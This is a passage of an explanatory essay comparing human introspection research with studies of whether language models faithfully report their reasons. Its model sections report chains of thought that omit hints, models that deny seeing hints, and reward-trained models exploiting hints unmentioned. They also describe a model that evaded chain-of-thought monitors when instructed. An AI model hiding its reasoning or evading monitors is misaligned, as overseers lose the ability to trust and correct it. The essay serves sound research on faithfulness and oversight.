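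The comparison is somewhat unfair to neuroscience. Brains have more redundancy than a chip, and losing a single neuron rarely has a visible effect. Damage to a brain area may also be more informative than damage to part of a chip, because evolution shaped parts of the brain for particular jobs, while engineers designed the chip to run any program. Still, the study shows that complete data and precise interventions are not enough to understand a system.

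Showing that a language model's answer fails when an internal feature is missing doesn't explain how the model computes the answer, just as finding a transistor that Donkey Kong needs doesn't explain how the processor runs the game. The addition experiments are more convincing because changing a table entry produced a particular wrong answer in a text that wasn't about addition. The evidence from modular addition is stronger still, because the recovered algorithm accounts for the network's answers on every pair of numbers.

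### What researchers can measure and change

Simon and colleagues, in arguing for learning mechanics, describe interpretability as the biology of deep learning. Biologists would envy its access to the subject:

| | Trained network | Fly or mouse | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Known exactly | Partly known | Partly known, largely from animals |
| Past experience | Developers can store every example in order | Experimenters control some of it | Mostly unrecorded |
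| Wiring | Every weight | A whole fly brain or a small piece of a mouse's, after death | Small pieces of tissue removed in surgery |
| Activity | Every unit on every input | Up to about a million neurons at once in a mouse | Averages over many neurons, or single neurons in some patients |
| Interventions | Any change, on a copy, as often as needed | Chosen types of cell, switched on or off by light | Magnetic pulses, or electrodes in some patients |

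Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired the work on the Jacobian lens, call exchanging one concept for another "an experiment that remains a dream for neuroscientists". Their theory holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They see the lens directions as a close functional parallel to this, but with physical differences. The directions are spread over the same units that do routine work, whereas Dehaene and Naccache think brains probably use specialised cells with long connections. The brain also sustains a thought by passing signals around in loops, which are largely absent from the language model.

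Neurons in the brain can also respond to several things, but some respond to a single person or idea. In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded from patients with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. One neuron responded to many different photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to other people. The researchers could test only a limited number of pictures, so they could not say what else might have activated it. A developer can run millions of texts through a language model to check a label, although the label may still be too broad or too narrow.

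Arithmetic allows a direct comparison. In 2022 Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients with epilepsy who were adding and subtracting small numbers. Some neurons were more active during addition and others during subtraction, whether the instruction was a word or a symbol. The researchers could tell from this activity which operation a patient was performing, but they could not trace the steps to the answer, as Lindsey and colleagues did for 36 + 59, or replace a step to see how the answer changed. To study how people add, psychologists still rely mostly on response times, mistakes and what people say.

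## Experiments on whether people know their own reasons

People sometimes describe correctly how they add. In 1987 Robert Siegler asked young children how they had solved a series of sums. Many said that they had counted up from the larger number, so for 3 + 9 they would count three more from 9. This method should take longer when the smaller number is larger. Response times followed this pattern closely on the sums where children reported the method, and much less closely on the others. The children's reports of this method were more faithful than Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1.

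A loan officer's reasons are harder to check. If the officer says that late payments led to a refusal, researchers cannot tell from response times whether this is true. They have to change a possible cause and see whether the decision changes, or collect many decisions and work out what those decisions depended on.

### Influences that people miss

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. When people are asked why they like someone, they consider what would plausibly make a person likeable, much as they would if the question were about a stranger. Their answer is right if the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know the results of their thinking. For example, most people can give their mother's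 maiden name at once, but they cannot say how they retrieved it.

In their best-known study, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was of the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when interviewers asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson had found the effect by accident, while trying unsuccessfully to influence shoppers through the smell of the garments.

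They also drew on an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging, and they typically saw within 45 seconds that they could tie a weight to a cord and swing it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Maier had also shown some participants a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, and all of them said that it had helped and the real hint had not.

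People can also get the direction of an influence wrong. In one experiment, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent, appearance and mannerisms more, although these were essentially the same in both versions. They denied that disliking him had affected their ratings of these features, and said the features had made them like him less.

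Other participants reported influences that had no measurable effect. In one study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to the emotional impact readers reported, but 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

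A loan officer who sincerely explains a decision could still omit something that affected it, cite something that did not, or reverse cause and effect.

### Participants and outside observers

If people infer their reasons from general knowledge, an outsider with the same knowledge should identify those reasons equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with women who read a long file on a job applicant at a crisis centre. They varied five factors. Four were in the file, which could describe the applicant as attractive, give her excellent academic credentials, mention a car accident, or say that she had spilled coffee during her interview. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant on four qualities and then said how each factor had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file said how such factors would affect their own ratings.

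Nisbett and Bellows measured the true effect of a factor by comparing the average ratings of participants who had and had not received it. They then calculated these correlations:

| Rating | Participants' reports with true effects | Participants' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

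Participants were very accurate about intelligence, probably because everyone knows that academic credentials are supposed to affect it. But the observers were just as accurate, with a correlation of 0.98. On the other three ratings, both groups were inaccurate. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that a correct report should count as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's prediction. This standard is sensible because a loan officer who says "I looked at the late payments" may be right simply because most loan officers look at them.

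The study is weaker evidence than the correlations suggest. Each correlation compares averages for only five factors. Each participant read only one version of the file, so nobody knows how a woman who read about the spilled coffee would have rated the applicant without it. If one woman said the coffee made her like the applicant more and another said it made her like the applicant less, both could have been right, but the study could not have shown this. In 1978 Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller criticised the statistical tests in several of these studies. They reanalysed the data from the job-applicant study and concluded that participants did have some access to their mental processes.

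### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) caught people giving reasons for their choices that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked why the person had chosen it. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

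Excluding two people who had seen how the trick worked, there were 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of them (13%) at the time. Even with later interviews and a generous definition of noticing, the total was at most 26%. People noticed more often when they could look at the faces for as long as they liked than when they had two or five seconds. They did not notice more often when the two faces were less alike.

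Some of the reasons participants gave for swapped choices cannot have applied to the original choice. For example, a participant might say she had chosen a woman for her dark hair when the woman she originally chose was blonde. Other reasons fitted only the original choice, such as a remark about a smile when the woman in the substituted photograph looked solemn. On average, explanations of swapped choices were as detailed, emotional and certain as explanations of real ones. Among people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

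The researchers call this effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presents it as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which the paper describes as widely cited but not continued by any research programme. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) reports that some philosophers also cite choice blindness to argue that human decisions are as opaque as those of deep networks.

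The experiment does not fully support that argument. The swaps show that people can fluently and confidently explain a choice they did not make, so an officer's confidence is poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. But the swaps do not show that the explanations of real choices were false. Someone who chose a face for its smile and said so would have been right, and might have sounded much the same as someone inventing a reason.

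The experiment tests memory as well as self-knowledge. A participant may have known why she preferred a face when she pointed to it, then forgotten which face it was because the choice had no consequences. Johansson and colleagues have no doubt that most people would have spotted the swaps immediately if they had been asked to look for them. In a later version with jam and tea, people noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. People could taste or smell these samples again, so poor memory for a photograph cannot be the whole explanation.

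### Split-brain patients

Some patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy invented reasons for their actions. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one such patient, P.S., two pictures at once. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, received a picture of a chicken's foot, and the right half received a snowy scene. Asked to choose related pictures from a set, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When the researchers asked why, he said that the chicken went with the foot, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

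The experimenters knew why the left hand had chosen the shovel. The half of the brain that answered them did not know, but it gave a reason without apparent hesitation. Gazzaniga concluded that the left half contains an "interpreter" that constantly makes up explanations for a person's behaviour.

The case shows that a person can sincerely explain an action without any access to its cause. It is hard to say how often this happens in people whose brain halves are connected, because only a small number of patients took part in such experiments, and surgery had removed the route by which the information would normally travel.

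### Were the tests fair?

Nisbett and Wilson conceded some weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some participants may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. If the factor under study was only one of several causes, people could also have been right that something else mattered more. We therefore cannot estimate from these studies what share of everyday explanations are wrong.

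In a critical review published in 2014, Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a more basic objection to the stocking study, arguing that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. If people examine the stockings from left to right and keep switching to the latest pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before, they will end up with the pair on the far right, but they will have compared quality at each step. A shopper who says "I chose these for their quality" would then be describing the comparison correctly. Nisbett and Wilson had similarly suggested that people might carry over a habit of shopping around before they commit themselves.

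*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and treat introspection as if it were reasoning or remembering. On this view, participants' failure to report the effect of position in the same study does not show that their introspection about the decision is unreliable.

The distinction is reasonable, but it is of limited help to a refused loan applicant. An officer who reads files in sequence and becomes stricter towards the end of the day may accurately describe how each file compared with the last. That explanation could be faithful to the steps of the decision and still omit the effect of the time of day. The applicant would want to know that an earlier appointment might have led to a loan.

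### Reports during the task

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended a different way of collecting self-reports, in which participants say each thought aloud as it comes, without trying to explain it. In work published in 1980 and 1984, they argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to while they perform a task. Someone multiplying 24 by 36 might say "four times 36, 144", then "20 times 36, 720", then "864". A researcher can check such a report against the person's mistakes. Someone who says "72" instead of "720" should end up with 216.

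By contrast, asking "why did you do that?" requires people to think about causes, which may lead them to the plausible theories that Nisbett and Wilson described. Nisbett and Wilson asked their questions seconds or minutes after the decision, and they agree that their studies do not rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted during a process or trained to observe it.

In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined the results of 94 studies to test the common worry that thinking aloud changes how people think. They found that it had almost no effect on how well people performed, although it tended to slow them down. Asking people to explain their thoughts did change their performance, which supports the distinction between reporting thoughts and explaining them.

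Thinking aloud is most useful when a person does a task one step at a time. It reveals much less about an experienced officer who looks at a file and immediately feels uneasy, because the unease may be the first thing the officer notices. A shopper thinking aloud about the stockings might say that each pair looked as good as the last. A researcher could then work out why position mattered, even though the shopper didn't know it did.

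### Guided interviews about a choice

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, tested whether skilled questioning after a choice could help people identify their reasons for it. They repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, again with three swaps per person. For two swaps, the experimenter asked for reasons in the usual way. For the other, the experimenter placed the photograph face down and interviewed the participant at length before revealing it.

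The interviewer led participants back to the moment of choosing by asking what they had seen, heard and felt, and did not ask them to justify the choice. If participants began to generalise or defend the choice, the interviewer brought them back to that moment. People detected 80% of the swaps that followed such an interview. Without the interview, the results were similar to those of the original experiment, in which people missed about 80% of swaps after the researchers corrected for the suspicion caused by a first detection.

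Petitmengin and colleagues conclude that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with expert help. Their result shows that people don't inevitably miss the swap. But part of the improvement may have come from keeping the photograph face down. In the usual procedure, people explain their choice while looking at the wrong face, which could interfere with their memory of the one they chose. The interview also gave participants more time to recall the chosen face.

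Noticing a swap also doesn't show that participants know why they made their choice. A participant could remember the chosen face perfectly and still be wrong about what made it attractive. To test whether participants know their reasons, researchers need a separate measure of what the choice depended on.

### Comparing reports with a model of the choices

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) obtained such a measure by fitting mathematical models to each person's decisions. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option came with a table of nine attributes, such as a home's size, its kitchen and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts.

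The basic model is a weighted sum, like the credit score. Suppose a renter gives size a weight of 0.75 and kitchen quality a weight of 0.20. On scales from 0 to 1, home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9. A is worth 0.695 to this renter and B is worth 0.555, so the renter chooses A. The shortcuts simplify this calculation:

- **One attribute:** the renter looks only at size and chooses A.
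- **Equal weights:** the renter counts size and kitchen equally. The totals are 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, so the renter chooses B.
- **Which is better:** the renter notes only which home wins on each attribute. A gets 0.75 for size and B gets 0.20 for its kitchen, so the renter chooses A.

A single choice of A is therefore compatible with several strategies, but 100 choices between different homes usually fit only one. When Morris and colleagues tested their method on simulated decision makers with known weights and strategies, it recovered both. Only 40% of real participants used the full weighted sum. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did, which may have made people's reports look less accurate than they were.

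The table shows how well people's reports matched the fitted models. The first homes experiment gave everyone the same choices, while the second generated new ones for each person.

| | Homes, same choices | Homes, new choices | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
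| Reported the whole strategy correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

About half the people choosing homes used a single attribute, and they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. The second row leaves them out, which lowers the figures only slightly. Guessing would identify the whole strategy about 17% of the time. People did much better than that but were still wrong more than half the time.

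The correlation may be lower for films partly because the weights are hard to fit. The films were real, and those with good plots probably tend to have good dialogue too. As with the near-duplicate columns in a linear model, very different weights can then fit the same choices almost equally well, so a mismatch does not prove that the person was wrong.

In a separate survey, 147 decision scientists predicted an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes experiments. Senior faculty expected only 0.32. However, the experts correctly predicted that 36% of people would report their strategies accurately.

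Morris and colleagues also applied Nisbett and Wilson's standard. More than 400 observers each saw all of one participant's choices and earned money for accurately reporting that person's weights and strategy. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so participants knew more about their own weights. Participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than observers to identify the whole strategy. This was a harder test than the one in the job-applicant study, where observers had seen neither the file nor anyone's ratings.

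### Is it introspection?

People could outdo observers without observing their own thoughts directly, for instance by remembering that they have always hated small apartments. Morris and colleagues think such knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who resembled their participant in age and other characteristics. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this explanation out. They suggest testing it with subtle visual cues that change how people choose, to see whether people can report a change they would have had no reason to expect.

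The philosopher Peter Carruthers offers another explanation. The National Humanities Center's *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (2011) describes his theory that people interpret their own thoughts much as they interpret other people's, but with additional evidence, such as inner speech and mental images. A renter who silently says "too small" has evidence that observers lack. The renter's advantage would then be real even if all self-knowledge is interpretation. An applicant who wants to know why a lender refused a loan needs the officer's report to be accurate, whichever explanation is correct.

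The favourable results may not extend to less orderly decisions. The participants had a labelled table in front of them and were told to pay attention to how they chose, though not that they would have to describe it later. The questions covered only the nine attributes and three shortcuts, so they could not have revealed an influence like the position of the stockings. Accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it, including how insightful people said they were.

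A student thesis by Farber (2026) found much less self-knowledge about food. It asked 471 people to make 27 choices each between foods that differed in nine attributes, and to rank the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave the top rank to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, barely above the 11% expected by chance. The study was not a replication of the experiments on homes and films. With only 27 choices per person, its estimates of what mattered most may often have been wrong. Morris and colleagues had used 100 choices because their simulations showed that they needed a large number.

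### Knowing a decision and knowing how one learned to make it

People seem to report their reasons most accurately when they are asked soon after doing a task step by step or making a choice that depends on a few facts they can name. They are bad at reporting influences that do not look like reasons, such as the order of the options or a general liking for someone. A loan officer who works from a printed file could probably say roughly how much the late payments counted. After meeting an applicant in person, the same officer might be unable to say how much the applicant's manner had affected the officer's judgement of their honesty.

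Suppose a loan officer correctly reports that a late payment counts twice as much as a ten-point rise in the debt ratio. The report makes the officer's decisions more decomposable, and if it covers everything that matters, a colleague could apply the same rule by hand. But it does not provide algorithmic transparency, because the officer has not explained how twenty years of cases led to that weighting, whether different cases would have led to another, or whether the rule will work for next year's applicants. Similarly, the participants who accurately reported a preference for large homes did not have to say how they had acquired it.

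An officer could try to answer these questions, for example by recalling an early default that left a lasting impression. But this would be another self-report about a cause, and a much harder one to test, because nobody can rerun the officer's career without that default. Nisbett and Wilson also expected reports to become less accurate with time, as people forget what influenced them and fill the gaps with stereotypes.

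People may not even notice that they have learned something. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which George Goethals and Richard Reckman asked high-school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing children to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed about busing met in small groups with another student, whom the researchers had secretly recruited to argue against the group's view. Most of those who had supported busing changed sides. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, warning that they would check the answers. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing all along, while students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their opinions accurately. No one said that the discussion had changed their mind. A loan officer whose standards had shifted in this way could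 accurately describe the current ones and still sincerely insist that they had never changed.

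## Experiments on whether language models report their reasons

Researchers knew that the students had misremembered their views on busing only because they had kept the students' original answers. With a language model, developers can keep a full record of its training and replies. They can ask the model for its reasons, as they would ask a person, and then check its answer by repeating the original question with one sentence removed, retraining a copy on different examples, or altering the activity inside the network.

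Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is closer to thinking aloud than to an explanation given afterwards, because the model can use what it has written when it chooses an answer. But the text need not include everything that affects the answer.

### Hints that change an answer

Researchers test whether a chain of thought leaves out something important by adding a hint to a question. They first ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask it again with an added sentence that says a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now picks C, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the chain of thought mentions the hint.

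According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They used cues such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers, or an authority who favoured one option. The cues systematically shifted the models' answers on a range of reasoning tasks, but the models did not mention the cues in their written explanations.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. When the researchers rewarded models in training for exploiting hints, the models used the hints more but mentioned them less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, a 2026 paper, reports that models sometimes denied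 seeing any hint in a question even though the hint had changed their answer.

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions. Five kinds of hint, each added to the question as text, together changed 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained little of the difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters had rates of 56.3% and 81.0%.

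Young also measured acknowledgement in a second way, by searching for keywords and letting three other models vote on the unclear cases:

| What the hint said about the suggested answer | Answers changed | Acknowledged (Claude Sonnet 4) | Acknowledged (keywords and vote) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
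| Data tags list it as correct | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| It came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

### What counts as acknowledging a hint

The two methods differ most on the hint that cites a professor. If a model writes "The professor says C, but let me check", and then argues for C on other grounds, a keyword search counts this as an acknowledgement. Claude Sonnet 4 had to classify whether the reasoning depended on the hint, and could reasonably classify this case as not depending on it. The same question arises when a loan officer's notes mention a manager's opinion of the applicant but give only the late payments as the reason for refusal.

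These choices make it hard to compare studies. Young measured a rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements, and the model may have changed between the studies. The results therefore do not show that models became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's content. Adding any sentence to a question can make a model switch answers, and Young counted every switch to the suggested option. This would matter most for the hint about an earlier conversation, which changed only 11% of answers. Adding an irrelevant sentence to the same questions would show how often models switch to those options without a hint.

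Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, the reasoning mentioned the hint about 87.5% of the time and the final answer about 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young calls this systematic suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked the models only to select one answer, not to justify it. Either way, a lender that passed on only the final answer would leave out most of what the model had written about the hint.

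The 2025 paper *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This can happen if the hint only prompts the model to recheck a step and the recheck determines the answer. The written steps would be genuine but incomplete, like those of the shopper who did compare the stockings but didn't notice that their position affected the choice.

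### Reading the reasoning for signs of misconduct

Incomplete reasoning can still be useful to a monitor (a person or program that reads it to catch misconduct). The monitor needs only some sign of what the model is doing, not a full list of the causes of its behavior. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues argued that chains of thought could remain highly informative to monitors even if they were not fully faithful.

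OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra, a model released that September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is less informative to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from such instructed tests, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, but still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model other than reading its chain of thought. The overview gives no rates for hints, so we cannot compare Astra with the models in Young's study.

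### Asking models for their weights

Hint tests measure whether a model mentions a cause without being asked. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report, when asked, how much each factor counted in their choices. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary people with random preferences.

Each person made one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. His weight for each attribute was a random number from −100 to 100, so he was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. He chose the condo with the larger weighted sum of attributes, as in the basic model of people choosing homes. The language models were given 50 choices for each person but never the weights.

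The researchers in effect taught each deep network to behave like a linear model whose weights they knew. To check whether the networks had learned these weights, they had each network make 50 new choices for each person and fitted a logistic regression to those choices. The fitted weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The models' earlier choices were not included in these conversations, so the models could not work out the weights from those choices. The table shows how well the reports matched the fitted weights.

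| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Random preferences, reports from the original models | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Random preferences, after learning them | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Random preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Other decisions, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Other decisions, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models had not been trained on the choices, and their reports were almost unrelated to the weights, so general knowledge about what people like cannot explain the correlations of 0.54 and 0.50. Both correlations are still modest, since even 0.54 accounts for only 29% of the variance in the weights.

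Plunkett and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on correct reports for 50 of the imaginary people, tested them on the other 50, and repeated this with the halves swapped. The weights for the other 50 were random, so the training could not have taught the models those weights and must have helped them report something they had already learned. The improved correlations are close to the 0.80 that Morris and colleagues found in one of their experiments with people, though those people had not been trained to report their weights.

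The last two rows cover characters who did not appear in the fine-tuning, such as Jean Valjean, who had to choose a cereal. The models relied on their own ideas of what these characters would want, and training on reports again made their reports more accurate. But common sense could have produced both the choice and the report, so this is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than the results for random preferences. The improvement is encouraging for anyone who only wants accurate reports, though the new decisions were still choices between options with listed attributes.

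Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether the models were introspecting. Fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices may have taught a model both to choose by certain weights and to state those weights, without its statements depending on how it chooses. Developers can find out how the models acquired the weights without a self-report, by reversing Macbeth's choices, retraining a copy and checking whether the preference reverses too.

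### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a model's internal activity and asked the model about the changes. For example, to find a pattern for "bread", he recorded a layer's activity as the model prepared to respond to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added a multiple of this pattern to the model's activity in another conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might inject a thought, and asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about.

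Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injection before mentioning the concept, since otherwise it might have noticed the concept in its own writing. The publicly released models gave no false positives in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey stresses that the models still usually failed. In one case he injected "ocean", and the model said it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm.

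To test whether injections simply make a model say yes more often, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. He found no increase in yes answers. The prompt affected the results, though. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

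Another of his experiments resembles the choice blindness studies. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a reply by Claude Opus 4.1, and the model then described the word as an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activity before the word appeared, it accepted the word as intentional. Its account of what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier activity as well as the text.

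### Do models know what they have detected?

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither model reported an injection in a total of 80 trials without one. Qwen detected up to 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials. Nearly three-quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple".

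Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but can't identify it, and then guess. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The models also made absurd claims. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen reported feeling as though it had hands, and in 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that setting it reported injected thoughts more often than it made either of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald still think the effect is real.

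In small models, a bias towards answering "yes" may explain all of the apparent introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, a 2026 paper, found that injections raised the probability of "yes" just as much for unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models could tell an injection from an unusual prompt. In some trials they injected nothing but told the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often mistook these prompts for injections. When the researchers added an option for manipulated text, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test may detect only a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim that models cannot introspect,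 and they could not repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, a 2026 paper, draws a more favourable conclusion from its results. It scores only the first token of the reply, so the model cannot infer the injection from text it has already written. The study identifies internal components that affect whether the model reports an injection and what position it reports, and treats this as metacognition in a functional sense. Much of the disagreement is about the definition. Singh and colleagues want evidence that the model represents its own state, and point out that a simple alarm triggered by unusually strong activity could also detect injections reliably.

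*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, another 2026 paper, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It found that some internal features respond to many kinds of injection and suppress other features that normally lead the model to answer no. Largely separate parts of the network produce the concept's name.

The same study also traced the ability to a stage of training. Before Gemma learned to act as an assistant, it reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the ability first appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers then varied this stage. Training on the better answers alone did not produce the ability, but training on pairs about any one of the subjects they tried produced it to some extent. This is a step towards algorithmic transparency because it shows which part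 of the learning procedure matters, although nobody seems to have predicted the result.

### Accurate reports and reports that merely predict

Even a model that detected every injection might be unable to identify why it refused a loan. A report of its reasons is accurate if it states what caused the decision. A report that helps people forecast the model's decisions without stating their cause is merely predictive.

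Suppose a lender's language model refuses everyone from one district and approves everyone else, but gives late payments as the reason for each refusal. In 90 of 100 files, the applicant either lives in the district and has late payments, or lives elsewhere and has none. Someone who believed the explanation would predict those 90 decisions correctly, even though late payments affected none of them. Their predictions for the other ten would be wrong, which would reveal the mistake. An auditor could also change only the district in a copy of a file and see whether the decision changed.

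A model's report can also be accurate without using information that only the model has. *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a 2026 paper, describes a dispute about temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. One study found that a model could identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. A later study found that another model could identify it equally well by reading the sentence, because the temperature was evident from the style.

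Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in experiments where models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the labels had no connection to the text's meaning, the models did little better than always guessing the more common label.

Felix Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model to predict its own behaviour, and it did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another study, models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, calls the evidence mixed. Binder's model may have worked out what it would answer and then described that answer, which would not require knowing the reasons for it.

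The source of an accurate report matters to an auditor because a report based on common sense is likely to be wrong when the model decides for an unusual reason. Because the weights in Plunkett and colleagues' study were random, common sense could not explain the models' accurate reports, but the models could still have been reciting stored facts about themselves.

A further test would be to change the internal activity that makes a model favour high ceilings. Its choices should change, and so should its report if the report depends on the same activity. If the model still reported the same weight for ceiling height as before, its report would not depend on that activity. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, a 2026 paper, proposes a similar criterion, under which a genuine report shares part of its computation with the decision. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 would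 probably fail, since the researchers found no carrying step in its addition. A model could pass and still give an incomplete report, for example by correctly reporting how much ceiling height counted but omitting a hint that also affected its choice.

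## Observing human decision makers from outside

A lender can study a loan officer's decisions without asking for reasons or examining the officer's brain. In policy capturing, a researcher records the officer's decisions on many files and fits a linear model to them, with the facts in each file as features. Suppose the officer rates 200 applications from 0 to 10, and least squares gives

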